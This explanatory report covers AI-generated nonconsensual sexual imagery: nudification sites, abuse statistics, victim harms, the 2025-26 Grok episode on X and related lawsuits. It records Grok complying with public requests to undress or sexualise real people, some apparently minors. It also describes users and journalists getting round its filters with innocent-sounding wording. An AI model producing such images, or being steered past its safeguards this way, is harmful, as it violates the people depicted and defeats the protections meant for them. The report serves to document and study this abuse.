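To stop the model from making sexual images, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used a classifier to remove pictures it rated as very likely sexual before training. *CE-SDWV* found that version 2.1 still produced sexual content. One reason is probably that a classifier misses some pictures in a collection of billions. Another is that swimwear adverts, paintings and medical illustrations pass the filter and show most of what a body looks like. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual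 Abuse Material Generation* (2025) points out that developers could prevent direct misuse by removing every picture of a person, but the model would then be far less general than any on the market.

Filtering sexual images out of the training data still helps, because a model trained on few such images generates them badly, and casual users may give up. But anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on sexual images to restore the ability. Removing a model's knowledge of particular faces would not stop Ilse Varrow's colleague, because he supplies her photograph himself.

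### From face-swapping to a single upload

Face-swapped pornographic videos began to spread on Reddit in late 2017. The software learned one person's face from many pictures and laid it over the face of a performer in an existing video. This wronged both people, since neither had agreed to it. Reddit banned its main forum for these videos in 2018. *From Celebrities to Anyone* explains that the early tools took considerable skill to use, so a small number of people made most of the videos, usually of famous women.

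MrDeepFakes opened in 2018 and became one of the biggest sites for sexual deepfake videos, with 12 million monthly users by November 2023. Its rules allowed only videos of celebrities, but British *GQ* had reported in 2019 on a deepfake of someone a user knew. Members could pay one another for custom videos. The site closed in early May 2025 with a message that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn and that the site had lost too much data to continue. Days later, journalists from several countries who had been investigating the site named a Canadian pharmacist as its key figure.

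A nudification tool is a website, app or chat bot that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. With these tools, many users no longer needed someone skilled to make the images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites an audit of 20 paid nudification sites, which required only an uploaded photograph and a click. Some also placed the person in sexual positions.

ClothOff, the best-documented example, sells credits that users spend on fake nudes. Its owner is a company in the British Virgin Islands whose staff, according to *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian*, work in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. *Der Spiegel* reported in July 2025 that the site drew between hundreds of thousands and several million views a month and had an annual budget of about €3 million. The company also owned at least ten similar services.

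Users have made fake nudes of minors with ClothOff, although its site said that processing pictures of minors was "impossible". In 2023, police in a town in southern Spain investigated such images of at least 20 girls aged 11 to 17, and a court later sentenced 15 local boys. The same year, students at Westfield High School in New Jersey used ClothOff on classmates' ordinary social media photographs.

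Most recently, general image editors that follow written instructions have become able to do what nudification tools do unless their providers prevent it, as Grok's users showed. Fake sexual videos are becoming easier to make too. *From Celebrities to Anyone* collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from one 4chan board between 27 January and 8 March 2026, and 34% of them were videos. Most of the videos last between five and eight seconds, and makers typically start from a single harmless photograph.

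In the study, 55.8% of the files showed people who were not celebrities, against 4.7% in earlier research. Part of this difference arises because earlier work drew heavily on MrDeepFakes, which did not allow videos of private people, while the 4chan board lets users request anybody. The study also relied on a language model to recognise celebrities, and the model was right on 88 of 100 test pictures. If every mistake had been a celebrity whom the model failed to recognise, the true share would be about 44%, still far above 4.7%. Private people therefore clearly make up a large part of the targets in this community, though nobody knows whether the same holds elsewhere.

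### Who pays, who advertises and who teaches

Nudification sites depend on ordinary internet companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind fake intimate images, cites an audit of 85 nudification sites by Indicator, a publication about online deception. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and Google's sign-in service worked on 53. Indicator valued the whole trade at more than $36 million, so companies of this size would lose almost nothing by refusing the business. The closure of MrDeepFakes suggests that such refusals can matter.

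Sites find ways around companies' refusals to serve them. A Bellingcat researcher found that ClothOff sent payments through fake websites to keep using services such as PayPal, which banned several of those websites. Apps that digitally undress people have also appeared in Apple's and Google's app stores, and the companies can remove them only after noticing them.

Customers do much of the advertising for nudification apps. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied six Reddit forums about sexual AI images and found that 3,683 of 78,308 posts (under 5%) mentioned a commercial nudification app. In one small forum, the share was 41.5%. About 9% of users mentioned an app, and most of the ten most active promoters shared referral links to more than one. Such links normally reward the person who shares them when someone new signs up.

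On 4chan, people make the images for one another without charge. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that a small group makes most of them, and that the most prolific member had produced 780 files. *It Takes a Forum* covered 4chan and Reddit between June and November 2025, and the University of Florida summarises its findings in *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026). Users the researchers call "educators" recommend resources, solve problems and answer follow-up questions, and 56.3% of them helped less experienced users become more advanced. Many users knew that what they were doing was illegal but continued. The researchers suggest concentrating on the educators, which seems sensible because there are far fewer of them than other users.

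### What surveys of adults measure

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, with samples matched to each population by age, gender and region. Of the respondents, 22.6% said that someone had taken, created or shared nude or sexual images of them without consent, or threatened to share them. This figure covers image-based abuse in general, including hidden cameras and leaked real photographs, so it is weak evidence about AI.

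Two other surveys come closer, but their results differ widely. Umbach and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which 1.2% of respondents said that someone had made deepfake nude or sexual images of them without consent. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites a survey by Flynn and colleagues in which 11.3% reported that someone had created such an image. The results probably differ mainly because Flynn's team asked about "digitally altered" images as well as deepfakes, which includes any edited photograph, even those made by hand before image generators existed.

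In all such surveys, people can report only what they know about. If Ilse's colleague makes a fake nude of her and keeps it on his laptop, she won't know it exists and will answer no.

There is less evidence about the people who make the images. *Behind the Deepfake* surveyed the British public and reports in its title that 8% create deepfakes. This does not mean that 8% make sexual images, because "deepfake" also covers jokes, film clips and face-swaps with friends.

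Most evidence from schools comes from individual incidents, like those in Spain and New Jersey. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, notes that schools have reported pupils using nudification apps on mostly female classmates. It also cites a study in which 17 American educators expressed growing concern, but that sample is too small to show what share of schools has the problem.

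### Counting generated images of child sexual abuse

Two organisations publish regular counts. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports from the public and technology companies.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counts images and videos that its analysts have judged both criminal and realistic. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 AI-generated still images for 2025, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF acted on that year. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 3,443 AI-generated videos for 2025, up from 13 in 2024, bringing the total of images and videos to 8,029.

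According to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), that total was 14% higher than in 2024, so the 2024 total must have been about 7,000, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images therefore seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025, and video accounted for all of the growth.

The number of still images has since risen again. In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the new number as 6,310. The comparison exaggerates the rise because 2025 was a low year for still images. The pace is almost double that of 2024.

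These figures depend on where analysts look and what they recognise. One person can generate many pictures of the same child, so the 6,310 images do not necessarily show 6,310 different children. The IWF says its analysts often identify a picture as generated only because they recognise the real victim it depicts, so some of the hundreds of thousands of pictures it counts as photographs are probably generated.

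NCMEC's figures are much larger, and many people have misread them. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the last of these:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Submissions by Amazon's AI division with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
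| Use of AI tools to alter existing abuse files, with no text request included | over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, with too little detail to say what | over 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate abuse images from an uploaded picture and a text request | over 30,000 |
| Abuse images that companies found in AI training data | over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed generated abuse images | over 7,000 |
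| Other uses, such as abusive chats | over 3,000 |

Only about one in 200 reports definitely concerned a user who had generated or possessed such images. Adding every category that might involve generated images gives an upper limit of roughly 315,000 reports, about a fifth of the total.

A Bloomberg investigation, discussed in Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, found that Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025 with the "Generative AI" box ticked. By Amazon's account, none of its reports concerned a generated image, but newspapers had described a flood of generated abuse images. Amazon had been checking its training data against lists of known abuse pictures, and had set the check so loosely that many of the matches were false. NCMEC's reporting form has a single box for everything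 connected with AI, so a company ticks the same box whether it has found an old photograph in its training data or a user has generated a new image.

NCMEC's count of files that its own staff labelled as AI-generated is a better guide. Staff labelled more than 158,000 between January 2023 and December 2025, while companies had marked only about 11,000 files that way. NCMEC also identified more than 275 children as direct victims of generated abuse images in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was somebody in the child's life.

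A third count comes from Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline that lets under-18s in Britain ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) records 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the images met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material in 221 of the 2025 cases and 268 of the 2026 cases. They did not confirm that AI had made the images, and the children's answers cover every kind of editing. The service began asking children whether the imagery was fake only in 2025, so part of the increase may come from children getting used to the question.

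These figures can't be added together because they count different things and overlap. Surveys count people, the IWF counts files, and a CyberTipline report may contain many files or none. If a British schoolgirl finds a fake nude of herself and uses Report Remove, her case counts as one report there, and the picture may also enter the IWF's yearly total. If an American platform finds a copy and reports it, NCMEC counts it again. The figures also leave out any picture that nobody finds.

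### Who is targeted

Studies of these images find that they mostly show women and girls. That was true of the models on Civitai, the IWF's figures and the classmates in the school cases. The most often quoted statistic, that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, predates modern image generators. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) dates it to a 2019 study, but the 2026 edition repeats it without the year. The 2019 study also found that the five most popular sites for pornographic deepfakes showed only women.

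Surveys of victims don't show the skew toward women seen on websites. Umbach and colleagues found identical overall rates of image-based abuse for men and women, and men reported higher rates than women in both their earlier deepfake survey and Flynn's. Websites mostly hold images of women because that is what viewers want to look at, whereas surveys also count threats, including pictures that a blackmailer sends to a victim and never posts on a public site. Several earlier studies found that men receive more threats than women.

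Women report more harm, however, in Umbach's survey and in most of the earlier studies it reviews. Gay, bisexual and transgender people and young adults were more likely to be victims. Most victims said a current or former partner was responsible, so fake nudes can be a tool of domestic abuse as well as a privacy violation. Kevin Butler, who led the University of Florida team, says abusers threaten to release real or fake pictures to stop a partner from leaving, reporting violence or seeking custody of children.

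### What victims describe

Most research on harm concerns real photographs. Umbach and colleagues review interview studies in which victims describe post-traumatic stress, depression, suicidal thoughts, isolation and a constant fear that the pictures will resurface. But in a survey of 957 victims by Nicola Henry and colleagues, 61.1% reported negative feelings such as shame, anger or fear, while 38.9% reported neutral or positive ones, such as feeling fine or finding it funny. The survey covered many kinds of incident, so it can't show how people react to fake nudes in particular.

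In Umbach's survey, 30.9% of victims had told nobody, and another 14.3% had told someone but made no report. Counts based on complaints therefore miss many cases.

A fake sexual image can do more damage in a community that attaches great shame to sex. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) found that participants rarely saw deepfakes as entertainment and described them as inherently dangerous. Stigma and family expectations made the likely consequences worse. The study asked women about their perceptions, so it is better evidence of their fears than of what happens to victims.

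### Does a fake harm less than a real photograph?

There is a reasonable argument that it does. A leaked photograph reveals something true and private, often because someone the victim trusted betrayed her. A fake reveals nothing, and she can honestly say it isn't her. As fakes become common, people may also stop believing any such picture, which would make denial easier.

A victim's denial that a sexual image is real works only if people believe it, and they may have no way to check. More importantly, much of the harm does not depend on belief. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* concludes that identifying a sexual image as AI-generated doesn't necessarily prevent the harm. Classmates who know a picture is fake can still pass it around to humiliate a girl. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) finds that victims of wholly generated pictures still feel humiliated, violated,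 anxious and no longer in control of how they are shown. It adds that researchers do not yet know whether these images cause a distinct pattern of trauma.

Fake intimate images are worse than real ones in one respect, because people can't protect themselves by not taking intimate pictures. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender generated one to use as blackmail. Fakes also harm victims of real abuse, because offenders can claim that genuine evidence is AI-generated.

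The hardest case to judge is a sexual picture that only its maker ever sees. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) separates the harms of distributing a sexual likeness from the harm of making one at all. It bases the second on an objection by the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron to exploiting one person's sexual identity for another's gratification. It is reasonable to treat making a realistic picture as a serious risk to the person shown, because its maker can lose it, leak it or send it in a moment of anger. That risk is absent from a private fantasy, which a sceptic could say is just as exploitative and which few people would punish. Whether making the picture wrongs her even if the file is never opened again is a moral question that surveys of victims can't settle, since she would not know about it.

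The evidence so far suggests that abuse with fake sexual images is not a minor version of abuse with real ones. But nobody seems to have compared similar groups of victims of each, so the evidence doesn't show that they are equally harmful.

### Sexual images that harm nobody in them

NCII is objectionable because it shows someone in a sexual picture without their agreement, so the objection does not apply to all sexual imagery. An adult may want erotic pictures of herself, a performer may license her likeness, and a novelist may want an illustration of two fictional characters. Adults have made and enjoyed erotic art for thousands of years, and banning all of it would restrict expression without protecting any identifiable person. Filters that block all nudity also tend to block paintings, breastfeeding advice and medical diagrams. Generated pictures of invented adults might even replace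 some pictures whose production exploited real ones, though this is not an established finding.

This case covers adults only. Sexual images of children are illegal in Britain even when they are cartoons, and the IWF argues that generated images can make viewers more likely to abuse a child.

The strongest objection to allowing sexual images of fictional adults is that they are more closely connected to real people than they appear. The model learned to draw bodies from pictures of real people, including performers who never agreed to this use, and an invented face may happen to resemble somebody. Anyone who runs an open-weight model that can draw naked fictional people can also supply a real person's face and make naked images of that person.

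A hosted provider can allow consensual sexual images and refuse nonconsensual ones, but it has little evidence from which to judge consent. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) confirmed 1,526 public conversations in which Grok complied with a request for a sexual image of a real person. In 57 of them, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The researchers counted those separately as possibly consensual, but could not verify the users' identities.

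## What did the Grok episode of 2025 and 2026 show?

Fake nudes of strangers were easy to buy before anyone used Grok to make them. In the last days of 2025, users of X (formerly Twitter) found that they could get similar images for free by replying to a post and asking Grok to change the clothes or pose of the person pictured. The chatbot's account posted the result in the same conversation, where that person and their followers could see it. The account posted more than 4 million pictures in nine days, and most estimates put the sexualised share at around half or higher.

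The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It reports the outcome of an investigation into X Corp., which runs the social network X, and xAI, which makes Grok. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.

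### From a new feature to a flood

People can use Grok through a chatbot built into X, through a separate app and website, or by mentioning the @Grok account in a public conversation on X. Anything the @Grok account makes there is public by default. Pictures from the chatbot, app and website stay private unless the user shares them.

According to the Privacy Commissioner, xAI enabled the @Grok account to generate pictures in March 2025 and to edit existing ones about a month later. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at keeping a face the same when it edited a photograph. On 23 and 24 December, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and download it or post it on X.

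The companies say they began investigating on 28 December, when they learned of the abuse. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. xAI added its first technical limits on 8 January 2026. It blocked the @Grok account from producing sexualised pictures of identifiable people and limited the account's image generation to paying users. On 14 January it extended the block to the chatbot inside X and to the separate app and website.

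*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), an article in *The New York Times*, reports that interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, also nine days, which is about 14 times as many. All of those 4.4 million appeared after the date when the companies say they started investigating.

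### How many sexualised images?

Several groups tried to measure how many sexualised images Grok produced, and each counted something slightly different. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The CCDH then scaled these counts up to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made in that time.

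Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find the pictures that contained women among 525,000 images from the first week of January, and another to classify whether those pictures were sexual. Journalists checked a selection by hand. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. According to TechSpot, Oh judged 85% of Grok's images to be sexualised.

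*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images from an earlier period, 25 December to 1 January. Google's Gemini model sorted the images by what they showed, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

| Estimate | Period | Share of images | Sexualised images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 65%, men, women and children | about 273,000 |
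| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | at least 41%, women only | about 200,000 |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | 85% | about 161,000 |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53%, people in minimal clothing | no estimate |

Over the full periods, the CCDH's rate gives about 3 million images in 11 days and the *Times* rate about 1.8 million in nine. Oh's hourly rate, if it had held for ten days, would give

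$$6{,}700 \times 24 \times 10 \approx 1.6 \text{ million}$$

This is close to the *Times* total, but partly by luck. If 6,700 images were 85% of an hour's output, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, while the *Times* count works out at roughly 20,000. Oh probably saw less than half of what the account posted, unless it was an unusually quiet day, and classed a much larger share of those images as sexualised than the *Times* did.

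The CCDH and the *Times* nearly agree on how many images Grok posted, and disagree mainly about which ones to count. The CCDH included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The *Times* counted only women and tried to err on the low side. Three million is therefore a reasonable figure for revealing pictures of any kind, but not for fake nudes.

The CCDH did not say how many of the images lacked the consent of the person shown, according to a report by the news agency AFP carried by SpaceDaily. The available evidence suggests that most lacked it. Bouchaud found that when users called on Grok in a reply, 97.5% of them were replying to somebody else's post. That figure includes ordinary questions as well as requests for images. But in the public Grok conversations described earlier, which were all about sexual images, very few users presented themselves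 as the person in the picture.

The figure for children is less certain. Each picture in the CCDH's sample represents about 230, so the 101 pictures found give an estimate of 23,000, with a typical sampling error of about 2,300. The larger uncertainty is in judging age from a generated picture. In Bouchaud's sample, Gemini rated 2% of the images, about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. A manual check of these found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal clothing, some of them very young. Applied to 4.6 million images, the rate from the manual check would give about 7,000. Bouchaud's sample came mostly from the days before the surge and was not strictly random, so the two figures don't contradict each other. It seems safe to conclude that there were thousands of such images, and it is quite possible that there were tens of thousands.

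Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, gave a much lower figure. Indicator quotes its "conservative" estimate of roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, or about 1,400 a day. This covers only the images that Copyleaks observed on the first day of the surge, so it is a minimum and a poor guide to the total.

The Privacy Commissioner did not endorse any of these figures and concluded only that the images existed, which the companies did not deny. When the office asked for the companies' own numbers, X Corp. said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for the separate app and website.

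The main estimates count images that Grok's account posted in public, so they leave out pictures that people made privately, including those made with the "Edit Image" button and never posted. These may have been worse. AI Forensics examined about 800 pictures and videos recovered from the separate service and judged that almost 10% showed very young-looking people in sexual scenes. The sample was not random, so this share can't be used to estimate a total. Indicator also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

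### Why a known ability became mass abuse

404 Media reported in May 2025, seven months before the flood, that Grok would undress people. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), which carries a report by the American broadcaster NPR, notes that updates to Google's and OpenAI's image tools in 2025 also let users put people in bikinis. Those companies did not have a comparable flood, so the ability alone can't explain what happened on X.

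The biggest difference from other tools was probably that the editing took place on X, where the photograph was already posted under the name of the person who shared it. With another tool, someone who wanted to undress a stranger in a photograph had to save it, find the tool, upload the picture and decide what to do with the result. On X, they could reply with a one-sentence request, and Grok would publish the edited image. Grok Imagine also kept the face recognisable from that one photograph.

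Public replies also advertised the feature, because every picture showed other users what Grok would do and how someone had asked for it. Beginners on the forums described earlier depend on experienced members to teach them, but on X anybody could learn from the replies they scrolled past. Bouchaud describes a case in which a teenager posted a picture of herself with a harmless request to Grok, and male users then added sexual and degrading requests under the same post. Grok complied with all of them.

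The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 users, an average of just over two each, although the sample missed some of their other requests. On 4chan, by contrast, a small group makes most of the images. Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of the sampled images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

It is less clear how much the "Edit Image" button contributed. The Privacy Commissioner treats its introduction as a point when the risk increased. But the button sent people to Grok's website, whereas the millions of images in the *Times* count came from the @Grok account, which had been able to edit pictures since the spring. Output also stayed fairly low for a week after the button appeared. Musk's post on 31 December and the attention it drew fit the timing of the increase better. The button may still have contributed by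 encouraging people to see everyone's photographs as available to edit.

The Privacy Commissioner found that X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, the model that Grok used before July 2025, but did not update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. The company argued that the account involved no new processing of data and was only another way to reach existing services.

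This is true of the data but misses the danger, because a picture does very different harm when it is posted under the victim's own photograph than when it is kept private. xAI's assessment did mention that people could use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the risk of occasional sexualised deepfakes as "low". It relied partly on a cap on requests from people who had not logged in, which was supposed to push abusers towards accounts that xAI could close. That might work against a few people who fear losing an account, but it does little against thousands of logged-in users who each ask for two pictures and see others doing the same.

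### The companies' account and the Commissioner's answer

X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that they never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes, and that "adversarial users" had got around their safeguards with innocent-sounding words. Those safeguards already included xAI's rules against pornographic likenesses of people and the sexualisation of children. Software also screened requests and results, partly by looking for particular words, and compared images with lists of known child abuse material. The companies also argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate.

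The most common words in the requests that Bouchaud collected included "bikini", "clothing" and "remove", which are plain descriptions of what users wanted. Some users certainly did disguise their requests, but evasion does not explain a safeguard's failure to block plain ones.

The companies said they responded quickly. They started their crisis procedure on 28 December, by their account, then searched for offending pictures, suspended accounts, reported some users to the police, and retrained safety staff. X Corp. reported in March that these steps had cut Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half.

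The Privacy Commissioner was not persuaded. X Corp. had not given the number of violations before the halving, so nobody could tell how many remained, and xAI gave no figures for the app and website. The companies also took more than ten days to introduce technical limits. The report also rejects the argument about users, because the companies built and host the tool.

Outside evidence suggests that the drop on X itself was larger than half. The Commissioner cites later figures from AI Forensics, in which the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing fell from more than half to close to 10% by 13 and 14 January. Fewer people could make images by then, so the number probably fell even more than the share. The drop followed the limits of 8 January, which shows that xAI could reduce the abuse quickly once it chose to. Much of the drop may have come from limiting the tool to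 paying customers, which is a poor safeguard on its own because a subscriber can make an undressed image of someone just as easily. Deleting existing images took longer, and Holyrood reports that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January.

The Privacy Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, saying that they had since improved their detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing, and had further restricted what non-paying users could make. They agreed to annual independent audits and quarterly reports with statistics. The report, published on 11 June 2026, concluded that the companies had not yet shown that the safeguards were effective.

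### Did the limits hold?

The restrictions held better on X's public account than elsewhere. Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that the account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. They also found that the restrictions did not reach Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also mentions reports that the app still undressed real people. These accounts are hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that it had extended its block to those services on 14 January. Perhaps the block was in place but easy to get around.

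After X announced its new limits, nine Reuters reporters tried dozens of prepared requests on Grok and still obtained sexualised images, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) found that some of the pictures and videos that Grok Imagine users had made public showed celebrities, and at least one politician, nude or in sexual scenes. xAI removed the links afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

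These tests show that the safeguards still failed sometimes, but not how often, because journalists looked for failures and reported the ones they found. Only xAI can measure the failure rate across all requests, so the quarterly statistics it promised would be more useful than more spot checks.

According to Michigan Public, NPR found by July that Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused a simple request to put a woman in a bikini. The free version of Grok returned a loading error, which may or may not have been a refusal.

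### What the lawsuits allege

Several lawsuits describe how the images affected particular people. The plaintiffs have yet to prove their claims in court.

In January an anonymous woman sued xAI, alleging that she had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and woken up to find that Grok had published a version showing her in a bikini. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that her lawyers accuse xAI of failing to filter sexual content out of its training data, as they say Google and OpenAI do, and argue that filtering would have made the deepfakes impossible. That last claim is too strong, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 still generated sexual content after such filtering.

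Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), say that a man used photographs of the girls, some from social media, and turned them into sexual images with a phone app that relied on xAI's technology. They say he traded these for images of other children. If so, limits on X and on Grok's own website would not have stopped him, because xAI also sells access to its models to other developers.

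In July, two more plaintiffs joined the case, and the plaintiffs added Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as a defendant, alleging that the same app had relied on its tools. One of the new plaintiffs, a woman in Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her from a single photograph taken when she was about 11. She also alleges that xAI sent only one tip about him to NCMEC, the American reporting centre, without the images or his internet address, and did not supply the address even after officials asked several times. xAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Stability AI said that it had "implemented robust safeguards". NCMEC has complained that many companies' reports contain too little information to act on.

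xAI has meanwhile gone to court against its own users. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes its suit against a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making child abuse material with Grok. It had filed at least three such suits by late November. Suing users supports the company's view that they are to blame, but a user's guilt would not settle whether xAI designed the tool carelessly.

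The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, who sued on 23 November, say that the weak safeguards were deliberate. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) quotes Virginia's claim that they were "not a failure but a feature", meant to win users for a lagging product. Virginia cites xAI's "spicy mode" for sexual content and published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent". It also alleges that X misled the public in January about its new limits, and that restricting image generation to paying users merely made the abuse profitable.

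The instructions are the strongest evidence here because they come from xAI itself. Both suits otherwise rely heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence of the scale of the problem. The Canadian report describes companies that failed to foresee a risk, which is a less serious charge than choosing to take it. The company replied that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) contrasts this reply with Musk's first reaction to the images, which was to laugh at them.

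The gravest allegation is that xAI trained Grok on real images of child abuse. On 26 August, a woman whose childhood abuse had circulated in images online for about two decades filed a proposed class action in California that makes this accusation, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*. Ars Technica calls the case the first to make it, and notes that the complaint gives little detail to support it. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports her claim that Grok produced new abusive images of her from the old ones, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified some of the new images.

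Generated images of a known victim don't prove that images of her were in the training set, since a user may have uploaded an old picture of her. The plaintiff's lawyers also cite the hashes of her images, but a hash match on X would show only that somebody posted a known file there, not that xAI trained on it. They also argue that X's terms let xAI train on posts, so any abuse image on the network could have ended up in the training data. That is plausible, since the LAION-5B dataset contained links to such images, though Ars Technica found no indication that xAI had used LAION's collection. The best test would be to compare xAI's training set with the lists of known hashes, but only xAI or someone with a court order could do this.

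xAI did not respond to CyberScoop, and SpaceX did not immediately respond to AFP. The nearest thing to an answer is Musk's post of 14 January, months before the suit, that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. It concerned what Grok generates rather than what it learned from, and it did not cover children in bikinis or transparent clothing, which made up most of the cases in Bouchaud's sample.

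Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that the plaintiff also alleges xAI trains Grok further on its own abusive output. If she is right, an image that one user requested in January 2026 could affect what Grok generates for others long after X has deleted the post.

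## What happens when generated images become training data?

The August lawsuit against xAI alleges that the company trains Grok on images Grok generated. Generated images can also reach later models in other ways, some of them deliberate. Critics worry that memorized photographs and faces will pass from one model to the next, that fake pictures of a person will shape how later models draw her, and that models will get worse as they train on one another's errors. Researchers have tested the loss of quality many times, and they have found real people's faces among supposedly invented ones. But no study seems to have followed a private photograph from one image generator into another.

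### How generated pictures get back into training

The simplest way is by accident. People post generated pictures on web pages, and a crawler copies them along with everything else.

Developers also generate pictures specifically for training. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) presents an open collection of 103.8 million captioned pictures. (It is unrelated to the survey of model-sharing sites with the same name.) Two Flux models and another image generator, Z-Image, made about 13% of the pictures. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), which describes an Nvidia image generator, lists 326 million captioned pictures from the web and 48 million made by Z-Image, also about 13% of the total. Generated pictures are attractive because each one comes with the request that produced it, which usually describes it better than alt text would.

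A model can also learn from its own pictures. The last stage of training for Nvidia's generator had 200 rounds. In each round it generated 32 pictures for each of 48 requests, which came to about 307,000 pictures in total. Another model scored the pictures, and training adjusted the generator's weights to make pictures like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores covered technical quality and how well each picture matched the request, so copying a real photograph would not have lowered a picture's score.

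In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate an already trained "teacher" model, usually so that it can generate images in fewer steps. Some forms train the student on large collections of images the teacher generated.

Finally, a hosted service may train on the images its users generate if its terms allow this, as some terms do for uploaded images. Outsiders know least about this route because many of the generated images never appear on the web.

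### How much of the web's imagery is generated?

There does not seem to be a reliable figure for the share of pictures on the web that are AI-generated. Even for text, which is easier to sample, estimates differ widely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found AI-generated text on nearly 25% of crawlable pages by August 2026. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reports a Pew Research Center study that found signs of AI-generated text on one in ten of 10,000 random pages collected in July.

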